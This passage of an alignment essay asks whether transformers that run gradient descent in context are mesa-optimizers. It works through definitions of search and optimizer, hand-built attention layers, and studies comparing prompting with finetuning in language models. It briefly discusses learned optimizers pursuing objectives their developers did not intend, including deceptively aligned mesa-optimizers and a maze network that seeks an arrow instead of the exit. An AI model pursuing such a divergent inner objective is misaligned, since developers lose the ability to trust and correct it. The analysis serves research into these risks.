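John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, rejected Vendrov's approach in the comments. He defines a search method as something that takes a problem or objective from a broad class and returns a solution that scores well. Gradient descent qualifies because it works on a very broad class of objectives. Wentworth agrees that almost none of its work goes into directly evaluating the consequences of actions, but he sees this as a sign of efficiency compared with listing the options and scoring each one, which he calls "brute force search".

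Vendrov objected that this definition makes search the same thing as optimization. It would include Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves linear equations directly, and Vendrov found it strange to call that a search. Another commenter thought that even a lookup table would count. Wentworth replied that the definition excludes methods that work on only a few problems. Wentworth added that AI researchers have historically used "search" in this sense, and that it is the sense that matters for the arguments about mesa-optimization.

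The boundary is vague, since Wentworth doesn't say how broad the class of problems has to be. But this sense is better than the others at including gradient descent while still excluding some systems. A programmer can give gradient descent almost any loss with a slope, whereas a thermostat accepts only a new target temperature and the doubling program accepts no objective at all. This sense also explains why Hubinger and colleagues would list learning algorithms next to planning algorithms without asking whether a gradient step involves comparing anything.

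It therefore provides the best support for the parity argument's third premise, that SGD is an optimizer. It also makes the fourth premise harder to defend, because a small transformer with squared error built into its weights accepts new data but not a new kind of loss.

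## Are training and in-context gradient descent the same algorithm?

Someone can accept that SGD is an optimizer and still reject parity if they find a relevant difference between the algorithm that trains a network and the one that runs inside it. The most obvious candidate is that the small transformers have squared error built in. In the 2022 LessWrong discussion of these networks, one commenter argued that this disqualifies them as optimizers.

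### A layer with its loss built in

Some programs can differentiate almost any function, while others only compute one formula that happens to be the derivative of some function. The commenter pointed out that the transformers are the second kind, so nobody could "retarget" them to another loss.

Suppose someone wants to solve the two-example problem by minimizing the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between predictions and targets. Each example then contributes the sign of its error times its input, so the gradient at w = 0 is (−1 × 1 − 1 × 2)/2 = −1.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, w should increase by 0.15, giving a prediction of 0.45 for an input of 3. The hand-built attention layer still predicts 1.5, which corresponds to increasing w by 0.5. A user can change the examples in the prompt, but not the loss function that measures how well w fits them.

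Changing the layer's matrices wouldn't help either. For absolute error, the value matrix would have to turn both (1, 2) and (2, 4) into −1. But (2, 4) is twice (1, 2), so any matrix that turns (1, 2) into −1 turns (2, 4) into −2.

The commenter thought someone could probably build a similar layer for absolute error, but it would again have a single formula built in. *It's All Connected* (2025) does something like this for sequence models, deriving update rules for layers that adjust a small internal memory as they process input. For squared error, the memory changes in proportion to the error times the input. For absolute error, only the sign of the error matters. The Huber loss, which statisticians use to limit the influence of outliers, uses the error but caps its size at a cutoff. With a cutoff of 3, the errors of −2 and −4 in the two-example problem count as −2 and −3, so the gradient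 is (−2 − 6)/2 = −4 and w moves to 0.4. In each case the designers derived the update rule, and the layer only applies it.

The commenter also argued that if optimizers don't have to be retargetable, the word "optimizer" is vacuous, because for any program one can find a function that is highest when the program does what it does.

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that this worry applies to gradient descent too. It proves that, for an attention layer followed by a small ordinary network, adding context to the prompt has the same effect as leaving it out and changing the network's first weight matrix. For example, suppose the attention layer outputs 2 without the context and 3 with it, and the next weight is 3. The product with the context is 9, and changing the weight to 4.5 gives the same product without the context.

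As more of the prompt arrives, the equivalent weight changes, and Dherin and colleagues write these changes as steps of gradient descent. But they point out that one can write any sequence of changes this way. If w goes from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.2, then to 7, these changes are gradient descent steps on the losses −5w, 3w and −68w, with a learning rate of 0.1. Their description applies to every prompt, and even to an untrained network.

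The case for the small transformers is better than this. The same squared-error formula accounts for what the hand-built layers do on every prompt, and in the two-example problem its value is lowest at the correct weight, 2. The commenter accepted that saying the networks implement "gradient descent on squared error" isn't vacuous, provided the phrase means one specific procedure and not a general procedure applied to squared error.

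With only one layer, though, it isn't even clear which loss is built in. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) describes linear attention as gradient descent on a different loss, minus the product of the target and the prediction. Averaged over the two examples, this loss is −5w. Its gradient is −5 everywhere, so the first step again takes w from 0 to 0.5. A second step would take w to 1, whereas on squared error it would take w to 0.875. A stack of two hand-built layers gives 0.875, so it fits only squared error, but a single layer fits both descriptions. It is therefore hard to say what a one-layer network's mesa-objective would be, especially since −5w has no lowest point.

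### Generic and fixed objectives

In the later exchange about GPT-4, one commenter described a base optimizer as gradient descent with a particular loss. Gradient descent in general takes two inputs, a model and an objective, and fixing the objective turns it into a base optimizer. The commenter argued that Hubinger and colleagues' phrase "the base objective" makes sense only on this reading.

The commenter used this point against GPT-4, but it supports parity for the small transformers, which also combine gradient descent with one loss. It would be odd to disqualify GPT-4 because its objective changes too easily and also disqualify the small transformers because theirs can't change.

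A critic could still defend both verdicts by requiring an objective that stays fixed while the system runs but that an engineer could replace. A route planner meets this requirement. So does an ordinary training program, because it can still differentiate other losses after one is filled in. To test whether this ability matters, we need a training program without it.

### A training program with the calculus done by hand

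Most training programs use automatic differentiation, in which a programmer writes the loss and the software works out the gradient. But a programmer can also work out the gradient on paper and type in the answer:

error = w × x − y, for each example

new w = w − 0.1 × average of (error × x)

These two lines contain no loss. On the two-example problem, they take w from 0 to 0.5 to 0.875, as the stack of attention layers does in effect. To minimize absolute error, someone would have to rewrite them.

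This is an ordinary way to train a linear model. The delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960, makes the same kind of update one example at a time, and *MesaNet* describes it as gradient descent on a quadratic loss for the latest input. Researchers still derive some gradients by hand. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald and colleagues worked out how to compute gradients efficiently through their new type of layer, which they used in language models with up to a billion parameters. The layer was only one part of those networks, but it would be strange to think that deriving more of the gradients by hand could eventually stop training from being optimization.

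The two-line program and a program that uses automatic differentiation on the same loss produce the same weight at every step, apart from rounding, if they start from the same weight and use the same data. If an optimizer has to be retargetable, only the program with automatic differentiation is a base optimizer. If it doesn't, the transformer's built-in loss is no reason to deny that the transformer is an optimizer.

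A critic can accept that the two-line program isn't a base optimizer, since the two programs contain different instructions. The critic might compare the programmer who did the calculus to the person who designed the bottle cap. But if someone trained two identical large networks, one with each program, only one network could contain a mesa-optimizer, because the other would have no base optimizer. Any gap between what the networks pursued and what their developers wanted would be the same in both. In that sense, the distinction would be useless to the people who introduced the term.

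The definition doesn't settle whether the objective must be replaceable. Hubinger and colleagues require an "explicitly represented" objective in their main text but only an "internally-represented" one in their glossary, and neither passage mentions replacing it. They do suggest building an optimization algorithm into a network so that the learned part supplies only the objective, which implies that they think of the two as separable. The two-line program is a borderline case. Anyone who knows calculus can recover the loss from the program's formula, up to a constant, but the program never evaluates that loss. Retargetability is therefore a reasonable reading of the explicit-objective criterion, but a critic who adopts it has to apply it to training as well.

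### How much of a circuit can change?

Another participant in the 2022 discussion liked the idea that optimizers are retargetable, but wasn't sure how to apply it. A transformer might be able to take a gradient step on the squared error, the mean absolute error or the largest single error, depending on the prompt. In the two-example problem, it would move w to 0.5, 0.15 or 0.2. Would that be enough to make it retargetable? What if no prompt could switch between the losses, but changing one number inside the network could? The participant asked how much of a circuit has to change before it is a new circuit and not the old one with a new target, and suspected there might be no clear cutoff.

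The attention layer itself provides an example. Suppose an earlier layer replaced the targets 2 and 4 with their signs, 1 and 1. The attention layer, with its matrices unchanged, would then compute

0.05 × (1 × 1 + 1 × 2) × 3 = 0.45

which is the correct prediction after one step on absolute error. We could say that the earlier layer retargets the attention layer, or that the two layers together make a new circuit. Either way, the trick works only for a step from w = 0, where the sign of each error is the opposite of the sign of its target. Later steps would need the original targets, which the earlier layer has overwritten.

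One of the rules in *It's All Connected* takes a squared-error step if the error is below a threshold and an absolute-error step if it is above. The threshold can depend on the context. For a single output, the rule is the gradient of one objective, the Huber loss, even though the layer seems to switch between objectives.

Automatic differentiation also has built-in formulas. It stores the derivatives of basic operations, such as multiplication, and combines them using the chain rule. These combinations cover almost any loss a programmer is likely to write, whereas the imagined transformer covers three losses. This suggests that retargetability is a matter of degree. The small transformers and the two-line program both have very little of it.

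The participant also mentioned a definition of capability that could make the question easier to test: a model is capable of a task if it can learn the task quickly compared with learning from scratch. An experimenter could retrain a regression transformer on problems with many outliers, where minimizing absolute error works better than minimizing squared error, and see whether it adapts faster than a new network learns. Faster adaptation would be some evidence that the transformer can reuse its procedure with another loss, though it might be reusing only its way of reading the examples.

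### A few steps, and no change to the weights

The 2019 definition of an optimizer requires a search, a space of possibilities and an objective. A difference between training and in-context gradient descent matters under this definition only if it affects one of the three.

One such difference is that the hand-built transformer takes one step per layer, while training may take millions of steps. This matters if search is a matter of degree, but the definition sets no minimum, and a training program that stops after five steps has still run the same algorithm.

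A forward pass can also contain a long optimization. At each token, the layer in *MesaNet* fits a linear model to everything in the sequence so far. It uses the conjugate gradient method, a faster relative of gradient descent, and can continue until the remaining error is small enough, so some sequences take more rounds than others. In one set of speed tests, von Oswald and colleagues used 15 or 30 rounds. This solver isn't a mesa-optimizer, because they built it into the layer.

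Another difference is that training changes weights. The blog post *gradient descent in activation space a tale of two papers* contrasts this with the theory that GPT performs gradient descent on its activations, the temporary values inside the network, updating them with each layer. The route planner example showed that an optimizer doesn't have to make lasting changes.

Whether a number is a weight or an activation also depends on which model we are talking about. *Test-time regression* (2025) describes layers that carry out SGD during the forward pass. Such a layer stores a small model and adjusts it after each example. If it uses the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1, an input of 1 with a target of 2 moves its stored weight from 0 to 0.2, and an input of 2 with a target of 4 then moves it to 0.92. A training program that uses SGD with a batch size of one would get the same numbers.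 These numbers are weights of the small model and also activations of the large network around it, and they disappear after the forward pass. In their 2023 paper on sequences, von Oswald and colleagues similarly describe the parameters of a transformer's inner model as "fast weights" in its short-term memory.

A more important difference from training is that the hand-built transformer lowers the targets instead of changing w. Repeating this matches gradient descent only because the model is linear. If the prediction is wx, raising w by 0.1 adds 0.1x whatever w is. If the prediction were w²x, a small change in w would have twice as large an effect at w = 2 as at w = 1, so the transformer would have to recalculate that effect after every step, which lowering the targets doesn't do. Its design therefore fixes the type of model as well as the loss.

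This difference is in the algorithm, so premise 2 doesn't rule it out. But the two-line program also works only for linear models, so a critic who excludes the transformer for this reason would again have to exclude a standard way of training.

Dherin and colleagues describe weight changes that support parity much less. They stress that the network never computes these changes, and that its output only matches what a different computation would produce. If being an optimizer depends on the algorithm a system runs, this kind of match isn't enough to show that the network is an optimizer.

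### Learned step sizes

A person usually chooses the learning rate in ordinary training, but the outer training process sets a transformer's inner learning rate, which is part of its weights. The two rates have different origins, but the procedure that uses them is the same. Hubinger and colleagues also discuss systems that learn to tune gradient descent, and they don't suggest that the tuned procedure stops being a base optimizer.

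Training and in-context gradient descent can both use step sizes that change along the way, so these don't separate the two levels either. *Test-time regression* points out that researchers used the connection between gradient descent and online learning (learning from one example after another) to develop Adam and other training methods with adaptive step sizes. It uses the same connection to derive layers with adaptive steps.

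### Is this meta-optimization instead?

If training tunes a gradient descent procedure that runs in context, then training may be a meta-optimizer and the in-context procedure an ordinary base optimizer. On AXRP, Hubinger described meta-optimization as happening one level above the optimizer we expect, and mesa-optimization as happening one level below. On this account, which labels apply depends on where we expected the optimizer to be.

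In the 2022 experiments, every training problem was a small learning task. Von Oswald and colleagues later acknowledged that this was explicit meta-learning, and that the way they trained the networks "forced" in-context learning. Since a meta-optimizer is an optimizer whose task is optimization, a critic can argue that these networks are meta-optimizers rather than mesa-optimizers.

One reply is that the training loss scored only the answer to the test question. It didn't reward gradient descent as such, and a network that found a better method would have had a lower loss. In-context gradient descent was a means to an end, which is how Hubinger and colleagues describe mesa-optimization.

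The 2023 experiments, which trained networks only to predict sequences, also weaken the objection. They don't remove it, because a network still had to learn each sequence's rule to predict it well. It is hard to distinguish a task that consists of learning from one that requires it.

But a system can belong to both categories. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a chain of AI services in which each service develops the next. They say that a service in the middle could be a meta-optimizer with respect to the service it develops and a mesa-optimizer with respect to the service that developed it.

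Even if the objection succeeds, it affects only whether the inner process counts as "mesa" and gives no reason to deny that it is an optimizer. The objection matters more to people who worry about unintended optimization, since the experimenters in 2022 deliberately trained their networks to learn from examples.

### The comparisons around a training run

Developers compare whole training runs, as well as learning rates and checkpoints, the copies of a network saved during training. In *MesaNet*, for example, von Oswald and colleagues trained models of three sizes and compared them with transformers and several other designs. The models had the same basic architecture apart from the layer under test, and the researchers scored each one by how well it predicted text it hadn't been trained on.

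If the base optimizer is this whole process, including the people, it meets the search criterion even if search requires comparison, but a gradient step inside a transformer does not. A critic can then reject parity and still hold that training involves an optimizer.

Some of what Hubinger and colleagues write fits this reading. They describe machine learning methods as selecting algorithms by "empirically evaluating their performance" on training data, which describes comparing checkpoints better than it describes taking a gradient step. They also say, in their example of the chain of AI services, that we could think of everything before the final service as the base optimizer.

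Hubinger and colleagues say that the base optimizer is conventionally a gradient descent process, and that they generally think of it as "a straightforward optimization algorithm" and not an intelligent agent. A development team, by contrast, contains several intelligent agents. They add in a footnote that some of their points would still apply if the base optimizer were an intelligent agent.

The comparisons also contribute little to the trained network's performance. Suppose developers train a network 16 times, save 1,000 checkpoints from each run and keep the best of the 16,000. This choice supplies about 14 bits of optimization by Hubinger and colleagues' measure, which counts how many times an optimizer halves the space of possibilities. Choosing the best of 16,000 large networks with random weights would also supply about 14 bits, but the chosen network would be almost useless. Nearly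 everything that makes the trained network good comes from gradient descent, so it would be strange if the final choice were the only reason to call the process an optimizer.

Some training runs don't involve any comparisons. A student might train a network once, using a learning rate from a textbook, and keep the last set of weights. If only the comparisons make training a search, this network has no base optimizer, so it couldn't be a mesa-optimizer even if it had learned to run a full tree search. The critic could reply that the textbook's author chose the learning rate by comparing earlier runs. But then the base optimizer would include experiments that other people did years before, and it would have little in common with the training algorithm that the parity argument compares with the one inside the transformer.

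## Does the argument reach large language models?

The fourth premise of the parity argument is only that *some* trained transformers run gradient descent in their forward pass, so a one-layer network trained on regression problems is enough to make it true. But alignment researchers mostly care about large language models, which learn from ordinary text. The evidence that these models run gradient descent on their prompts is much weaker.

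Researchers have looked for in-context gradient descent in large language models in three ways. Some rewrite a model's equations in the form of gradient descent. Others compare a model that has examples in its prompt with a copy finetuned on those examples, which means its weights were updated by gradient descent. A few intervene on the model's internal values to find out which parts produce the behaviour. The first method shows an algebraic equivalence and the second shows matching behaviour, but identifying a mechanism requires evidence from inside the model.

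### The claim that GPT finetunes itself

*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) makes the boldest claim, that in-context learning is "implicit finetuning" in which GPT turns the examples in its prompt into weight updates and applies them to itself through attention.

Their argument uses the same link between gradient descent and linear attention as the hand-built regression layer, in which errors serve as values and inputs as keys, but it starts from attention and interprets it as gradient descent. They drop the softmax from GPT's attention, treat the values of the example tokens as "meta-gradients", and treat the sum of each value times its key as a weight update.

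The backwards version is much less informative. In the regression layer, the values of −2 and −4 were the errors on the two examples. Suppose some other attention head gives the same tokens values of 7 and −3. With keys of 1 and 2, the "update" is 7 × 1 − 3 × 2 = 1, and the algebra still works. But 7 and −3 needn't be errors on anything, so there may be no meaningful loss that the update lowers. A sceptic on LessWrong similarly complained that, by this reasoning, every transformer performs gradient descent, whatever it has learned.

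Dai and colleagues also tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They compared each model when it had up to 32 examples in its prompt with the same model when it had none but had been trained on those examples. The training used the examples in the same order, taking one step on each and changing only the key and value matrices.

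| Measure, averaged over six tasks | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the answers that finetuning corrected, share that prompting also corrected | 86% | 89% | none |
| Similarity of the changes in attention outputs | 0.19 | 0.23 | about 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention weights, prompted and finetuned | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.34 and 0.36 before finetuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.19 | 0.21 | about 0 for random weights |

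These results show only that the two methods behave similarly, and the match is not very close. The similarity scores would be 1 if the methods had identical effects. The 86% is weaker evidence than it looks, because prompting worked much better than finetuning overall and so was likely to get most of the same questions right anyway. On one sentiment task, for example, the smaller model's share was 92%, while its accuracy with prompting was 93% on the whole dataset. Random changes are also a weak comparison. As the LessWrong post pointed out, two changes that both improve a model may resemble each other more than they resemble noise, even if they come about in different ways.

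Dai and colleagues also added a version of momentum, which speeds up gradient descent by averaging over past gradients, to attention. In a model with 350 million parameters, this raised average accuracy on six in-context learning tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the analogy with gradient descent could have inspired this improvement even if it doesn't accurately describe standard attention.

### Untrained networks get similar scores

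*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found problems with the measures and the baselines.

The score for attention outputs can be high even when the changes are unrelated. Dai and colleagues scaled each output to length 1 before subtracting the model's output without examples. Suppose that output is z, and prompting and finetuning each add an unrelated random vector √3 times as long as z. Each result is then twice as long as z. After scaling and subtracting, both differences have a component along −z, so they point partly in the same direction and score 0.25. When Deutch and colleagues removed the scaling, the average score for the real model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

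They then tried the same test on a network with random weights. An untrained network can't learn in context, so its score can't be evidence of a learned optimizer. Averaged over the five datasets they report, both models scored about 0.09 for attention outputs. For changes in attention weights, the trained model scored 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15, mostly because of one dataset. So training may have produced some of the resemblance in attention weights, but there is no sign that it produced the resemblance in outputs.

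The order in which layers run also gives reason to doubt that a forward pass could finetune its own network. In finetuning, the error at the output travels backwards, so the change to an early layer depends on all the later ones. In a forward pass, the early layer finishes before the later ones start. Deutch and colleagues call this constraint "layer causality" and designed a version of gradient descent that respects it, in which each layer predicts the next word and is updated using only its own prediction. This raised the similarity of attention outputs from 0.102 to 0.167 and that of changes in attention weights from 0.267 to 0.336. The scores are still low, and they warn that part of the improvement might have an irrelevant cause, such as larger updates.

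None of this counts against the regression transformers, which fit a separate, much smaller model to the examples in the prompt instead of finetuning themselves. The smaller model's gradient is simple enough for a layer to compute. Deutch and colleagues point out that researchers use "gradient descent" for both implicit finetuning and fitting a smaller model. The fourth premise needs only gradient descent on *some* loss, so fitting a small model inside GPT would satisfy it, although implicit finetuning would be the closest possible parallel to training because the inner process would adjust the same network.

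### Prompting and finetuning have different effects

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two hypotheses. The weaker is that *some* weights make a transformer's in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent on a given task. The stronger is that the weights produced by pretraining on text do so for any well-defined task. The regression experiments support the weaker hypothesis, but Shen and colleagues argue that the results provide little evidence about the stronger one, because the experimenters trained and tested those transformers on the same kind of problem.

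They also argue that the hand-built weights are very unlike those of real models. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an open language model with about seven billion parameters, more than 99.99% of the entries in the hand-built key and query matrices would be zero, while the real matrices are far less sparse. This is weak evidence, because a change of coordinates would fill in the zeros without changing what the layer computes. A better objection is that the construction divides the learning rate by the number of examples, so the weights are right for only one prompt length. Language models handle prompts of many lengths, and nobody has explained how they would adjust the learning rate for each.

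Shen and colleagues also argue from the order of the examples. A gradient step on the average loss is the same in any order, but language models often change their answers when the examples are shuffled. Shen and colleagues tried ten orderings of eight news classification examples, and LLaMA-7B's output varied much more with prompting than with finetuning. Deutch and colleagues reply that order does matter if gradient descent takes one example at a time, as in Dai and colleagues' experiments. But Shen and colleagues also tested SGD and Adam, and found prompting more sensitive to order than either. Their result rules out a plain step on the average loss, but not every relative of gradient descent, since a version that gave recent examples more weight would also depend on order.

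Finally, Shen and colleagues compared the outputs of prompted and finetuned models on four datasets. They finetuned either all of LLaMA-7B or a single value matrix, where the regression work suggests an inner model might be. The ten most likely next words overlapped less between prompting and finetuning than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Accuracy was also poor after finetuning on eight examples, at 36% to 49%, and it took 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%. They suggest that a prompted model recognises the task and uses what it has already learned about it.

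These differences are strong evidence against implicit finetuning, although 200 passes over a few examples is much more training than a forward pass could plausibly imitate. They are weaker evidence against a small inner model. Shen and colleagues say that they couldn't search every part of the network for one, and they call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

Two of the same researchers later found differences inside newer models as well. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) compared activations in Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with up to four billion parameters in *IA2*. Prompting and finetuning on the same examples produced fairly similar activations near the first and last layers but different ones in the middle, where they expect a model to process the examples as a set. The two methods also produced different levels of confidence. On a news task with four examples, a Qwen3 model was right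 about 30% of the time with either method, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 0.13 with prompting and 0.52 with finetuning.

Mishra and colleagues then trained models to reproduce the activations that prompting causes, before finetuning them as usual. With four examples of a sentiment task, this raised accuracy from 65% to 90%, slightly above the 85% that prompting achieved. Weights can therefore store something very similar to what a model gets from its prompt, but ordinary finetuning on a few examples doesn't produce it. This counts against the view that prompting already works by finetuning.

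### Replacing a prompt with new weights

Dai and colleagues had to approximate attention by dropping the softmax before they could rewrite it as a weight update. In 2025, Dherin and colleagues avoided this approximation by proving that a change in weights can exactly replace the context. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to the designs of real language models, including Gemma, Llama and Mistral.

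In one test, researchers asked Gemma 3, a small Google model, for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt, changed the weights according to their formula, and got the same forecast, word for word. With less precise arithmetic, the two outputs matched on 87.5% of tokens, and a more stable formula restored the match to 100%.

Goldwaser and colleagues find the new weights by first running Gemma with the prompt and recording what each layer produces. They then solve for weights that give the same result without the prompt. Because this method computes the update from outputs the model has already produced, it doesn't show that Gemma trains itself on the prompt.

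Each set of new weights also works for only one token. In the earlier example, the context raised an attention output from 2 to 3, and changing the next weight from 3 to 4.5 had the same effect. If the context raises the output for another token from 4 to 5, the equivalent weight is 3 × 5/4 = 3.75. Training, by contrast, gives a network one set of weights for all later inputs.

Goldwaser and colleagues prove a very general algebraic equivalence, and they state that their proof doesn't show that a transformer runs this learning algorithm. Dherin and colleagues offer some behavioural evidence that the implicit updates resemble learning. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the updates lowered the test loss at about the same rate as SGD finetuning and pointed in similar directions. But this evidence again comes from regression problems, not text.

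### Evidence from inside the models

More direct evidence comes from disabling parts of a language model. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) did this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared two kinds of attention head that other researchers had proposed as the source of in-context learning.

Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Function vector heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as naming a country's capital. To identify function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt recorded each head's average output on prompts that demonstrate a task. They then inserted this average while the model processed a prompt with scrambled answers, and measured how far this restored the correct answer.

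Disabling the function vector heads badly reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt. Disabling induction heads reduced it only a little, as long as the main function vector heads stayed intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, the effect was about the same as disabling heads at random.

This identifies part of a mechanism, since changing the heads changes the result, but it leaves open how the network gets from the examples to the task representation. Gradient descent could in principle produce that representation, much as it produces a weight of 0.5 that summarises two examples in the regression problem. But recognising a familiar task seems at least as likely. When a prompt lists countries and their capitals, the capital of Germany is already stored in the model's weights, and the examples only have to indicate that the task is to name capitals. The regression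 transformers couldn't retrieve a stored rule in this way, because every problem used a new one.

Later work also suggests that language models use more than one method. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave models sequences from random walks around a network of linked points. A model could predict the next point by copying earlier moves or by inferring the network's layout. When the sequences mixed two layouts, the models represented both at once, and transplanting activations from late layers almost completely transferred a preference for one of them. They conclude that copying and inferring the layout run in parallel. Copying doesn't need a gradient, though the inference might use one. The transplants show that the model's representation of the layout affects its predictions, but they don't show how the model worked out the layout.

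Even when a probe finds the right quantity inside a model, the model may not use it in the way a researcher expects. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a case in which probes on OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, gave accurate readings but the matching interventions failed. The paper also notes that most research on in-context algorithms relies on outputs or theoretical constructions instead of examining the model's internals. It cites a theoretical argument by D'Angelo and Flammarion that language models learn in context by mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent. If experiments confirmed this, the parity argument would have a much better case for language models, but the theoretical argument alone isn't evidence of what happens inside them.

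### If language models use another procedure

The fourth premise could still be true of language models. It requires only that a model run gradient descent on one kind of prompt, perhaps a list of number pairs, so it could hold even if in-context learning is not always gradient descent. But nobody has yet identified such a case in a model pretrained on text.

If large language models don't learn in context by gradient descent, the parity argument doesn't apply to them, because their training and in-context learning don't use the same algorithm. This is also a problem for critics who accept the symmetry but deny that gradient descent searches. Their reply rules out search in training, but not in a language model that uses some other procedure.

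Such a model might even have a better claim to be a mesa-optimizer. If a network stores the rules "add one", "double" and "square", and its prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, "add one" fits only the first pair, "square" fits only the second, and "double" fits both. If the network chooses "double" by checking each rule against both pairs, it compares options and so meets the strict version of the search criterion, which a gradient step fails. If the examples activate "double" directly, without any scoring, the network doesn't meet that criterion. Yin and Steinhardt's results are compatible with either mechanism.

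### A weaker argument: both lower a loss

A supporter of parity might try to do without the shared algorithm:

1. Training is optimization because it lowers a loss on data.
2. A language model's loss also falls as it reads more of its prompt.
3. So reading a prompt is optimization too, whatever the mechanism.

The second step is easy to check. Researchers can compare how well a model predicts the 500th token of a passage with how well it predicts the 50th, and it usually does better on the later one. The first step is the problem, because the 2019 definition depends on the algorithm a model runs, and a falling loss is only an effect of that algorithm.

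For example, a program could predict that each word will be followed by whatever followed it last time. In a novel about Elizabeth Bennet, it would fail to predict the word after the first "Elizabeth" but would often be right after later ones. Its loss would fall as it processed more of the novel, even though it contains no loss function, follows no gradient and compares no alternatives.

Language models do something similar with their induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt measured how much models improved between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads reduced this improvement more than disabling function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. So the improvement that supports the second step comes partly from copying.

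The supporter could require improvement on a very wide range of tasks as well as a falling loss. This would exclude the copying program, and it resembles Wentworth's idea of search as general problem solving. But a large enough collection of rules of thumb could also do well on many tasks, so the supporter would still need evidence about the algorithm the model runs.

The other option is to give up the 2019 definition for the programmers' looser sense of "optimizer", but then the copying program qualifies too.

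## If neither level searches, what becomes of mesa-optimization and its risks?

If searching means comparing options, the 2019 definition conflicts with SGD, one of its main examples of an optimizer. Wentworth's looser sense of "search" avoids this conflict. Anyone who prefers the strict sense has to give up either the search criterion, the claim that SGD is an optimizer, or the assumption that "optimizer" means the same in "base optimizer" as in "mesa-optimizer".

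### Drop the search criterion

An optimizer could be defined as any system that represents an objective and uses it to decide what to do. The word "uses" is needed to exclude a dashboard that displays a route's travel time but lets the driver choose the route. The early commenter who doubted that learning algorithms search was happy with a definition like this, since those algorithms have a clear objective.

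In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski argues for dropping search, partly because the concept is ambiguous. Brute-force search is at one end of a continuum, followed by searches that use rules of thumb, then methods such as Newton's, which exploit the structure of a problem but still take repeated steps. Next are calculus, which finds an answer directly, decision trees, and finally lookup tables. Gradient descent presumably belongs near Newton's method. A strict comparison test would draw the line just before gradient descent, and it is hard to see why systems should become safer at that point. Demski considers two systems equally worrying if they are equally effective at pursuing a bad objective, whether or not they search.

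Demski considers one alternative test, which is whether a system represents its objective explicitly. Suppose two networks are trained on mazes with an arrow at the exit. One contains a map and the target "reach the arrow", while the other contains many rules of thumb about when to turn left. If someone moves the arrow away from the exit, the first network will go to the arrow in every new maze. The second may get lost, but probably in a different way each time, so its mistakes don't serve a consistent goal. Demski argues that there is little reason to expect a system to be misaligned in a consistent direction unless it has compressed its strategies into something like an explicit objective.

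A commenter disagreed, arguing that a single value could be spread over many interlocking rules of thumb that together have the same effect. People sometimes do this when they want the benefits of acting on a motive without appearing to have it. Demski thinks explicit objectives might be what researchers can build a successful theory around, but doesn't treat them as the whole problem either.

A drawback of dropping search is that a thermostat with a target temperature now qualifies, as does the guided missile that Demski had said lacks a goal in the 2019 sense. Dropping search also doesn't settle the parity argument. The hand-built attention layer and SGD both qualify if a formula derived from a loss counts as representing it. If the loss itself has to be present, neither the layer nor the two-line training program qualifies.

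Demski also has a broader category, the "mesa-controller", which covers any learned strategy, even a memorised one, that effectively steers towards an objective. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that this includes every highly competent policy, in which case we could just say "competent policy". Demski responded by excluding systems that are totally myopic, though without settling on a definition of myopia. The idea is that a question-answering system trained only to give a good next answer may answer badly, but it isn't steering the world towards an objective. The regression transformers seem myopic in almost any sense, because each forward pass outputs a prediction and leaves nothing behind, so they probably wouldn't count even as mesa-controllers.

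### Keep the search criterion and exclude SGD

The critic applies the definition strictly and accepts the result. Some of Hubinger's later remarks fit this reading of the definition, but not the critic's conclusion about SGD. In an exchange collected in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, asked whether Hubinger was using "mesa-optimizer" in the paper's sense or more loosely. Hubinger meant "something mechanistically implementing search", and probably wouldn't count a bag of heuristics unless they guided a planning process.

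Denying that either level searches contradicts Hubinger and colleagues, who count training as optimization. A worse problem is that if SGD isn't an optimizer, it can't be a base optimizer, so a chess network that SGD had trained to run a full tree search wouldn't be a mesa-optimizer. The same network would be one if an evolution strategy had trained it, because evolution strategies compare options. Yet the network would play the same moves and pose the same risks in both cases.

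A critic who excludes SGD therefore also needs either a new word for whatever trains a network or a new meaning for "base optimizer".

### Treat "base optimizer" as a role

"Base optimizer" could mean any process that shapes a model to do well by some criterion. Then only the trained model would have to pass the search test.

This fits how Hubinger and colleagues introduce the term "base optimizer", as a name for the learning algorithm that produced the network. It also fits *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), a popular explanation of their paper, which describes a mesa-optimizer as an optimizer "one level down from you" and says that evolution for a long time optimized animals "very mechanically".

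The main worry about mesa-optimizers remains even if neither level searches. A network trained on mazes could still learn to seek the green arrow instead of the exit, whether training scored thousands of candidate networks or followed a gradient. Hubinger and colleagues' claim that training reaches a mesa-optimizer only along a path of fairly steady improvement is also unaffected, because it depends on training being local, not on training comparing candidates.

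The role needs limits. Someone who copies a network's weights to another computer also produces a model, in a sense, but without shaping it by any criterion. SGD shapes the model according to the loss, which determines every step.

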